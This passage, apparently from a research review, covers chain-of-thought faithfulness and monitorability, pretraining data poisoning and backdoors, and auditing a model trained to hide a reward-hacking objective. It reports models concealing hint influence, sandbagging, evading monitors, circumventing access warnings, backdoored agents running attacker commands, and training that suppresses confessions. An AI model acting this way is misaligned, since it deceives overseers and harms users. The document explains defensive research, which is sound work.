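Faithfulness is the degree to which a written chain of thought reports what influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured one part of it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two reasoning models (models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering) multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. In the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, they counted how often its reasoning acknowledged the hint. If the hint changed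 the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out a cause. Reasoning that does mention the hint may still leave out other causes.

The experiments used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had given the same answer before, and an answer supposedly obtained without permission. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of the selected cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on correct answers raised disclosure only modestly before it levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit the hints for reward disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

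Suppose a model answers 100 questions without a hint and never chooses the option that the hint will suggest. With the hint, it switches to that option on 20 questions, and its reasoning discloses the hint on 5 of those 20. The disclosure rate is 5/20, or 25%.

But a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. Suppose asking the 100 questions again without the hint would switch four answers to the hinted option by chance. The hint then caused at least 16 of the 20 switches, but nobody can tell which 16. If all five disclosures are among those 16, the disclosure rate is 5/16, or about 31%. If four of the five came from chance switches, it is 1/16, or about 6%.

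In general, let p₁ be the share of runs with the hint that give the hinted answer, p₀ the share without it, and D the plain disclosure rate. At least a fraction

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the hinted answers had the hint as their cause. Fu and colleagues prove that the disclosure rate among those answers lies between

max(0, (D + R − 1)/R) and min(1, D/R)

provided that only the hint differs between the two sets of runs. In the example, p₁ is 0.20, p₀ is 0.04, R is 0.8 and D is 0.25. With no chance switches, both bounds equal D. OpenAI's researchers use the upper bound in their own tests, which gives the model the benefit of the doubt.

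### Twelve newer models

In March 2026, Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, several released in the preceding months. He used 498 questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched to the hinted one (calculated from his counts) and the percentage of those switches in which the reasoning disclosed the hint, as judged by two methods.

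| Hint | Answers switched | Disclosed, Claude as judge | Disclosed, keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 10.9 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 34.0 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 25.6 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 47.3 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 54.1 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

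The disclosure rate averaged 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference, and two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, differed by almost 25 percentage points. Developers therefore need to measure each model separately.

These rates are much higher than those of 2025, but the difference is not evidence of progress. The rate for DeepSeek-R1, which was in both experiments, rose from 39% to 74.8%, and Young attributes this to more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model. Comparisons within his experiment are more informative. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale disclosed hints more often than R1, and Qwen3.5-27B did so more often than the older QwQ-32B from the same family (68.3% against 56.3%), so some newer models probably do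 disclose hints more often.

The choice of judge also matters a lot. The keyword method counts any mention of a professor as disclosure and passes only the remaining cases to a panel of language models, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Almost every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that only about half relied on his opinion. A mention would be enough for a monitor that only flags cases for closer review, but not for someone who wants to know why the model answered as it did.

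Young counts every switch to the hinted answer as an effect of the hint, though some may happen by chance. His sixth hint added no text and only reordered the options to put the target first, yet 186 of 5,976 answers switched. If that many switches happened by chance with each of the other hints, the disclosure rate would be between about 10% and 50% for the supposed earlier answer, and between 78% and 84% for the unauthorised answer key. The low rate for the supposed earlier answer is therefore much less certain than the high rate for the answer key.

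Users who see only the final answer get far less information than a monitor that reads the reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. They may, but answers to multiple-choice questions are usually short, which would explain much of the gap.

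### Does every influence have to appear?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint giving a professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder for arguments for option B and find decisive ones. Those written arguments did produce the answer, even though the reasoning omits what prompted the search. The hint experiment would count this as a failure, and for some purposes it is one, because the model would have chosen differently without the hint.

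Models may also disclose some influences much more readily than others. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. A single faithfulness score for R1 would be a poor estimate of either rate. For catching harmful behaviour, the 94.6% rate matters more, and the omission of helpful hints may be tolerable.

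This is roughly why OpenAI's researchers prefer to measure monitorability, which is whether a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is not completely faithful, but a monitor that can supply that fact can still follow it. Monitorability fails if the relevant information is missing or if the monitor can't interpret it.

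Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a similar division in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They ask whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything the person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models did well on both measures in late 2025. The test covers only ordinary behaviour, and the researchers say it can't replace tests of models that deliberately avoid detection.

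### How OpenAI tests monitorability

In OpenAI's tests, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. There are three kinds of test:

- An intervention test adds something to the task, such as a hint, and asks whether it influenced the answer. This is close to the original hint experiment.
- A process test uses problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem, and asks which steps the model took.
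- An outcome-property test asks about something that a grader can establish separately, such as whether a coding agent cheated on its tests.

Only the third kind directly concerns misbehaviour. A model could do well on the first two and still leave out of its reasoning that it was about to delete someone's files.

For outcome-property tests, the score (called g-mean²) is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of good runs that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the bad runs and clears 90% of the good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, since it clears nothing. Intervention tests use the upper bound D/R for the first factor.

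Chance switches caused a mistake in an earlier version of these tests. One test measured whether monitors could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Its score seemed to fall during a large training run, as if the model were learning to hide its sandbagging. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and that the remaining cases were ordinary wrong answers, so monitors had no sandbagging to detect.

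They now divide the 60 runs for each question (30 with the intervention and 30 without) into two groups. They use the first group, with 60% of the runs, to check whether the intervention had a clear effect. If it did, they compute the score from the second group. A lucky result in the first group can still qualify a question, but it can't inflate the score. With this change, too few questions qualified late in the training run for OpenAI to report a score.

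### The decrease in GPT-6 Astra

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, states that the new model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

According to the system card, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths, and a monitor that also saw the actions usually did worse with Astra too. Most of the reasoning-only monitor's gap came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. In three of the tests, that gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length.

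Two tests showed a decrease even with long chains. In one, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the model's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, much as in the hint experiments. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did.

Astra also needs written reasoning less than Sol does. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any steps, Astra solves half of the mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, while Sol solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a monitor that reads only written reasoning could miss much harder work than before.

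A third change is that Astra can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. It succeeded in 60.9% of chains of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI treats this as an early warning, because a model that can shape its reasoning might be able to make it misleading. But this ability isn't a direct measure of monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the relationship between them across 12 models depended on the instruction and the monitorability test used. Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when instructed to.

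OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it did better than Sol on the company's alignment tests. In one test of 54,218 simulated coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour in this test by judging the models' chains of thought, so part of the drop could come from Astra's reasoning revealing less. Other tests looked more directly at what the models did. After an access warning, for example, Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These results make it likely that Astra's behaviour did improve, but they don't show how much of the drop in flags came from that improvement.

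### Keeping the reasoning readable

The best argument for preserving readable reasoning is that hard tasks still require it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk of missing misbehaviour may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without writing steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also reports that a task's difficulty affects how much the written reasoning matters. It tests this by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether they change what the model writes next. If they do, the model is evidently using those steps.

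Training can make written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If an automated grader sees the reasoning and gives lower scores when a model admits to cheating, the model can get a higher score by continuing to cheat without admitting it. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that training against such monitors encourages concealment. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI therefore aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought. Anthropic (2025) wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought.

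This separation can fail by accident. OpenAI found that graders had seen chains of thought in some of its training, and argued that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

However, keeping graders away from the reasoning is not enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant grading of this kind affected Astra, yet Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to do without reasoning. OpenAI is still investigating why this control grew.

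Ordinary training can also teach a model to use a shortcut without reporting it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints, 75% of which were correct, so the model could get about that share of the answers right just by copying the hints. With standard reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong hints and seldom mentioned them. Four modified training methods all made it mention them substantially more often.

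Fu and colleagues also trained models to describe how added information affected their answers, and monitorability generally improved. But on one set of tasks with Qwen3.5-4B, the score based on the upper bound rose by 12.45 points while the score based on the lower bound fell by 6.22, so it's unclear whether the monitor caught more of the answers that the hint had caused. Rewarding disclosure also risks teaching a model to produce disclosures that the grader scores highly, which would be hard to distinguish from honest ones using the same grader.

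The decline in Astra may not extend to other models. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8's written reasoning reflects its subsequent behaviour well. This helps predict what the model will do, but a model can do what it wrote and still leave out why. Outsiders may not see the reasoning at all. The AI Security Institute found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks, which would make monitoring harder for anyone who can see only the summaries.

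For now, developers have good reason to keep reading a model's reasoning and to investigate when it looks suspicious, but reasoning that looks clean is much weaker grounds for trusting the model, especially when it is short.

### Reading activations as a check

OpenAI is also considering monitors that read a model's activations, the internal numbers that the role confusion experiments examined with probes. A hint that changes an answer must also change some of the activations, whether or not the model mentions it. A probe might therefore detect a hint's influence even when the written reasoning leaves it out.

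*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) builds a test of this kind. The researchers added a sentence to each question in which the user tentatively suggested the correct answer. They kept the cases where the model answered incorrectly without the suggestion, answered correctly with it, and never mentioned it. They then removed the suggestion, gave the model the question and its finished reasoning, and trained probes on the activations at the end of the text. Removing the suggestion prevents a probe from succeeding merely by detecting its words in the context.

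It also limits what the probe can establish, because the activations come from the model rereading its reasoning with the suggestion removed, not from when the suggestion changed its answer. A successful probe would show that reasoning written to fit a suggested answer leaves a recognisable trace, but it wouldn't show that the researchers had found the process that produced the answer.

As with the role confusion probes, showing that would require editing the activations. Researchers could look for a pattern that appears when the hint is present, remove it while the model answers the hinted question, and see whether the original answer returns. They could also add the pattern to a question without a hint and see whether the answer moves towards the hinted one. Removing or adding random patterns of the same size should have no such effect. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* makes the equivalent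 change to the written steps. That can show that the text affects the answer, but it can't locate an influence that bypasses the text.

Even a successful test of this kind would apply only to the influences the researchers tested. The model could represent another influence differently, and a new version might need new probes. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model would have to rely on its developer. And a probe needs examples to learn from. Researchers can produce thousands of examples of a hint they wrote themselves, but not of an objective that nobody knows the model has.

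## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

Language models learn mainly from text that developers collect from the public web, so anyone who publishes a web page might influence a future model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models to find out how much text an attacker needs. They found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they tested, even though the largest models learned from over twenty times as much text as the smallest.

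### From a web page to a model's weights

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that it better predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text. An attacker without access to the developer's computers can still publish pages in which nonsense always follows a certain rare phrase. If the developer collects these pages and its filters don't remove them, training will make the model more likely to write nonsense after that phrase. The rest of the data does little to correct this because hardly any of it contains the phrase.

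The attacker doesn't need a website either. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under someone else's article would end up in training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then simulated planting comments there and processed the pages with the tools behind Dolma 3, an open training collection. The step that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed the filters. The overall chance for a random page is therefore

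0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the collection would have to try about 186,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which a program could easily do. But the comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might be far too few. The simulation also left out the spam filters and moderators of real websites.

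### Four kinds of damage

Poisoned data can simply make a model worse. Developers are likely to notice this, because they run standard tests of ability throughout training.

Poisoned data can also give the model a general bias, for example towards one company or government. Banerjee and Aarne consider political bias the least worrying way to make a model serve an attacker, since ordinary evaluations can detect it fairly easily.

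Such evaluations can easily miss a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent in 2028 that writes subtly flawed software only when it recognises American code. The attackers could also require a second trigger that the developer's tests would be unlikely to include, such as the name of a particular agency.

A model with a hidden loyalty would work out for itself when it could help the attacker, perhaps by weakening one customer's software and giving another bad advice. Souly and colleagues tested something much simpler, and no experiment described here has produced such a model by poisoning its pretraining data.

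### How the experiment worked

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computation, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and ran every combination three times.

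According to a summary by Anthropic, whose researchers took part, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write nonsense after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training.

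They gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token. A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely options. Random text has a very high perplexity. The team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

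The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500. In the successful attacks, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

### Why a constant number matters

In an earlier study, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data. The table compares that assumption with the 250-document result, using the average document length of 1,680 tokens.

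| Model size | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The attack on the 13-billion-parameter model succeeded with 250 poisoned documents. It would have needed about 155,000 if success depended on their share of the training data. A larger training collection therefore did not protect the model by diluting the poison. It may even help the attacker, because it draws on more places where someone can publish.

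The number of poisoned documents needed is only roughly constant across model sizes. In Anthropic's chart for 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others. The effect was weakest in the smallest model even though poisoned documents made up the largest share of its training data, which fits earlier evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples. With 500 documents, the effect was much more similar across the four sizes. The team tested no amounts between 100 and 250 documents, so the true minimum could be anywhere in that range.

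Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

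Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would enter the training data could always make that page longer. This limits the practical importance of the findings, because getting any text into the data may be a bigger obstacle than writing enough of it.

### Larger models, harder behaviours and later training

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and nobody has published a similar test on a frontier model. The trend across the tested sizes gives no reason to expect that size alone will protect larger models, but it may not hold for them.

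Writing nonsense is also one of the easiest behaviours to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety rules or insert flaws into code.

Finally, developers train a model extensively after pretraining, which might remove the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training.

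### A backdoor that survived agent training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., October 2026) tested a harder behaviour and the effect of later training. The researchers pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used only clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

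One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which is more worrying because the victim's own request can contain it without any further action by the attacker. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

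| Model size | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests. The most effective documents stated, in the style of technical documentation or a note about a software change, that the trigger called for the command. Documents that acted out a conversation with an agent were far less effective, with a success rate of 3.2% for the largest model with the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that the statements teach the model a supposed fact, which later training in tool use doesn't contradict.

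These results show that clean training afterwards can't be relied on to remove a harmful backdoor, but not that 250 documents can plant one. The 0.1% share in this experiment was roughly 500,000 documents. When the researchers cut this to 2,500, the rare string produced the harmful command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250, which reliably produced nonsense. The complexity of the behaviour probably matters, though the models and the later training also differed.

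The growth with model size also doesn't test the constant-number rule, because all three models were trained on the same amount of data. A larger model might need fewer poisoned documents, but this experiment can't show how its larger training set would affect the result.

A general bias seems to fade more easily than a backdoor. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the largest model chose the attacker's favourite 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After training to follow instructions, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the bias, the opposite of the pattern for the agents' backdoors. Bias may fade more easily because ordinary training examples affect how a model compares companies but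 not how it responds to a rare trigger.

### Backdoors in the written reasoning

A backdoor can also corrupt the evidence that a monitor would use to catch it. In *Unreal Thinking*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models so that a trigger changed both the written reasoning and the answer. The reasoning then leads towards the attacker's answer, so a user who compares the two may find no contradiction.

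This attack came through an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users attach to an open model, perhaps because someone advertises it as an improvement. The attacker controls all of the adapter's training, and so has much more power than someone who can only publish web pages. The study therefore provides little evidence about pretraining, but it gives users a good reason to check where an adapter came from.

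### Did public code repositories backdoor DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on training data are already happening. Their example is DeepSeek R1, as described in *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025). Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher, had published a repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. When a user asked R1 to look up Pliny's work and free itself in the same way, it dropped its restrictions. According to the post, this worked without an internet connection, so R1 must have learned the jailbreak from the repository during training.

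This is plausible, since developers commonly train on public code. But the post shows none of R1's training data. It also doesn't report whether the same request worked with an invented name in place of Pliny's. If it did, the repository would not explain the result. R1 could also have learned about Pliny from the many online discussions of these jailbreaks.

In a similar case, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max found Pliny's text through a search tool. Vitaly Simonovich, a Cato Networks researcher quoted by The Stack, classed that case as indirect prompt injection and said it would count as poisoning only if the model had learned from the repositories. On the published evidence, the R1 case is suspected poisoning, not a confirmed backdoor.

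There is better evidence for an older, cruder case that the same article mentions. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist remarks. Tay had no hidden trigger, and its behaviour was obvious almost immediately.

### Keeping poison out

The first defence is to record where each piece of training data came from. These records let a developer trace a suspicious behaviour to its source and remove the source before the next training run, though they don't stop an attack. DeepSeek could probably settle the question about R1 by searching its own records. Graf and colleagues also suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added.

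The second defence is filtering. A filter that removed 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few to poison the model in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But an attacker could publish 25,000 documents, and a filter that caught 99% of them would still leave 250. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly every poisoned document. The most effective poisoned documents in their work looked like ordinary technical writing.

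Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed nonsense and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Deleting every mention of a subject may not remove the poison either. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes fine-tuning data that made models favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, even after the researchers removed the samples that mentioned it. The effect appeared in several model families, including GPT-4.1 and Gemma-3.

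Records and filters don't help if an intruder can change the data after it has been checked, so the third defence is to protect the training systems. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, logs that nobody can secretly alter, and programmes to detect disloyal employees. In their 2028 scenario, spies use stolen passwords to study the company's filters, then publish poisoned code that will pass them. Developers of fully open models publish their filters, so attackers can test poisoned data against them, but outsiders can also search the training data for poison.

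### Scanning a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data and has to examine the model instead. In February, Microsoft (2026) announced a scanner that does this for open-weight models. AI News (2026) reports that users don't need to know the trigger or the resulting behaviour in advance.

The scanner exploits the fact that a poisoned model tends to memorise the poisoned examples. It makes the model generate text without a prompt, since some of that text may contain the trigger. It also looks for the trigger's effects inside the model, including unusual attention patterns. The Hacker News (2026) reports Microsoft's claim that three such signals reliably reveal backdoors with a low rate of false alarms.

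When backdoors are rare, even a scanner with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag about ten clean ones and probably the one with the backdoor, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. A company could still use the scanner to decide which models to examine more closely.

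The method should work best when the trigger is a fixed string the model can repeat word for word. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. A scanner could generate many more texts with little compute, but it would have to recognise the few relevant ones. The test covered only this step, so it does not give a detection rate for Microsoft's whole scanner.

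A scanner may not always need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also set off the backdoors it studied. But Souly and colleagues found that their models mostly ignored strings similar to the trigger, so a scanner can't rely on finding a substitute. A hidden loyalty has no trigger to find, so auditors also need ways to search for a model's objectives.

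If all four defences fail, software can still limit what the model does. Hu and colleagues think that checking an agent's commands before they run is more practical than guaranteeing clean data, because an agent with their backdoor must eventually issue a command, whatever the trigger. Such checks would work less well against an agent that writes subtly flawed code, since the user asked it to write code.

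### Is integrity neglected?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies and governments pay less attention to secret changes in a model than to theft of its weights. Companies have strong reasons to prevent outages because they lose money when a service fails. The research organisation RAND has published a detailed account of the threats of theft and the defences at each level of security. Banerjee and Aarne say nobody has produced an equivalent for secret changes.

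The priorities that Gekker and colleagues collected from specialists provide some support for this. Of the ten ranked most important, one is tamper-resistant hardware to protect weights and another is protecting weights, code and data while a system runs. None is specifically about poisoning or backdoors, though the item on auditing AI systems could include them. The specialists may have considered poisoning and judged it less urgent, which would be reasonable given how few real cases anyone has confirmed.

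The argument that this problem is neglected is strongest for standards and government programmes, and weaker for research. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute all took part in the 250-document experiment, and Microsoft built its scanner within months of it.

Banerjee and Aarne make four proposals to the US government:

- Intelligence agencies' teams would test the security of AI companies' systems, while private specialists tried to poison frontier models.
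- The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write voluntary security guidance covering a model's whole life.
- The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where developers and security agencies share information about threats.
- Research agencies such as DARPA would hire three programme managers, for detecting subverted models, securing infrastructure and controlling AI systems in use.

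The poisoning exercises look the most valuable, because they could show whether results from small models also hold for frontier models. They would need care, since a planted backdoor might be hard to remove from an expensive model. Using a backdoor that triggers harmless behaviour, like the nonsense output in Souly and colleagues' experiment, would reduce that risk. The specialists in Gekker and colleagues' study also support the information centre, ranking the sharing of threats and incidents second in importance.

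The voluntary guidance fits less well with the rest of the argument. Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives alone won't produce enough investment in integrity, and guidance that companies may ignore does little to change those incentives. The guidance would be more effective if government agencies refused to buy models from developers who didn't follow it.

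## Finding an objective hidden in a model: the auditing experiment

A model can learn an objective that its developers never intended even if nobody has tampered with its training data. After pretraining, developers often train a model further with a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The first model learns to write answers that score well, and can learn to exploit any systematic errors in the reward model's scores. Such errors are easy to find. For example, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often wrongly gives higher scores to answers with redundant spacing or made-up content.

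Good answers in ordinary tests don't show which objective a model has learned. Suppose one model has learned to help users and another to get high scores from the reward model. They give the same answers except where the reward model is wrong, and a tester who doesn't know about those errors may never ask a question that reveals the difference.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model of the second kind for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained it to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal this, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it. Three of the four succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study.

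### Implanting the objective and hiding it

The original model was trained in three stages. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated these stages, with some changes, on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B.

In the first stage, the model learned from synthetic documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to answers that include needless decimal places or end by recommending films. This stage gave the model the knowledge it needed but did not reward it for using that knowledge.

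The second stage rewarded the model for acting on that knowledge. Marks and colleagues trained it on example answers and then used reinforcement learning. The replication used direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to write the better one. Another language model judged which answer was better, based on which exploited more of the 52 errors.

Both teams left five errors out of this stage. The replicated model exploited those five as well, although training had never rewarded it for doing so. A version that only copied high-scoring answers did not generalise to them. This is the best evidence that the model had acquired a general objective and not just a list of habits, but it might simply have learned to do whatever those documents mention.

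The third stage trained the model to hide its objective. Hiding it also helped the model pursue it, because one of the 52 errors was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour. Claude, acting as an automated interrogator, tried to get the model to confess, and the researchers trained the model to favour replies that revealed nothing. Confessions fell almost to zero, even when the interrogator already knew the objective.

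One conversation from the replication shows how little an ordinary user would notice. The assistant explained photosynthesis, gave its efficiency both as a percentage and as odds, and recommended some documentaries. When the user asked why, the model from before the third stage cited errors in reward models. The final model said it found odds helpful for making information accessible.

### Three ways to look for it

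An auditor who has access to the training data and notices that the model keeps adding chocolate to recipes could search the data for passages about chocolate and find documents that explain the habit. Anthropic later gave the same task to automated auditors, and its *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) identifies a tool that searches training data by meaning and tools for examining the model's internals as key to their success. However, the search works so well partly because the researchers planted the objective through documents. If a model picks up a habit from a faulty reward model, its training data probably contains no description of that habit.

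A second method makes the model write in a role other than the assistant's. The concealment training covered only what the model says as the assistant, but the model can continue any kind of text. In one version, the auditor has the model write the user's next message. Before the replicated model learned concealment, it wrote a user who complained about unnecessary decimal places and suspected that training had caused them. In another version, the model completes a passage about "the assistant" and the cause of its strange behaviour.

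In the original experiment, the model revealed information about the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's message and in 11.4% when it completed a passage. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues took 100 samples with each technique, and both rates were close to zero after concealment training. If the true rate were 1.2%, there would be about a 30% chance (0.988¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 samples revealed anything, so the two results for writing the user's message may not conflict. At 11.4%, 100 failures would be almost impossible, so the replicated model seems to resist passage completion better than the original did.

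The third method uses a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations down into many features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of content. In the replicated model, one feature was active when the model quoted a country's population, used needless decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote. It was also active on the documents from the first stage. These behaviours look unrelated, so a shared feature suggests they have a common cause.

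But the researchers already knew which behaviours belonged together. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. An auditor who saw that might well have dismissed it. Sheshadri and colleagues say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the answer. They also didn't edit the feature to check whether it causes the behaviours.

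### Why plant an objective?

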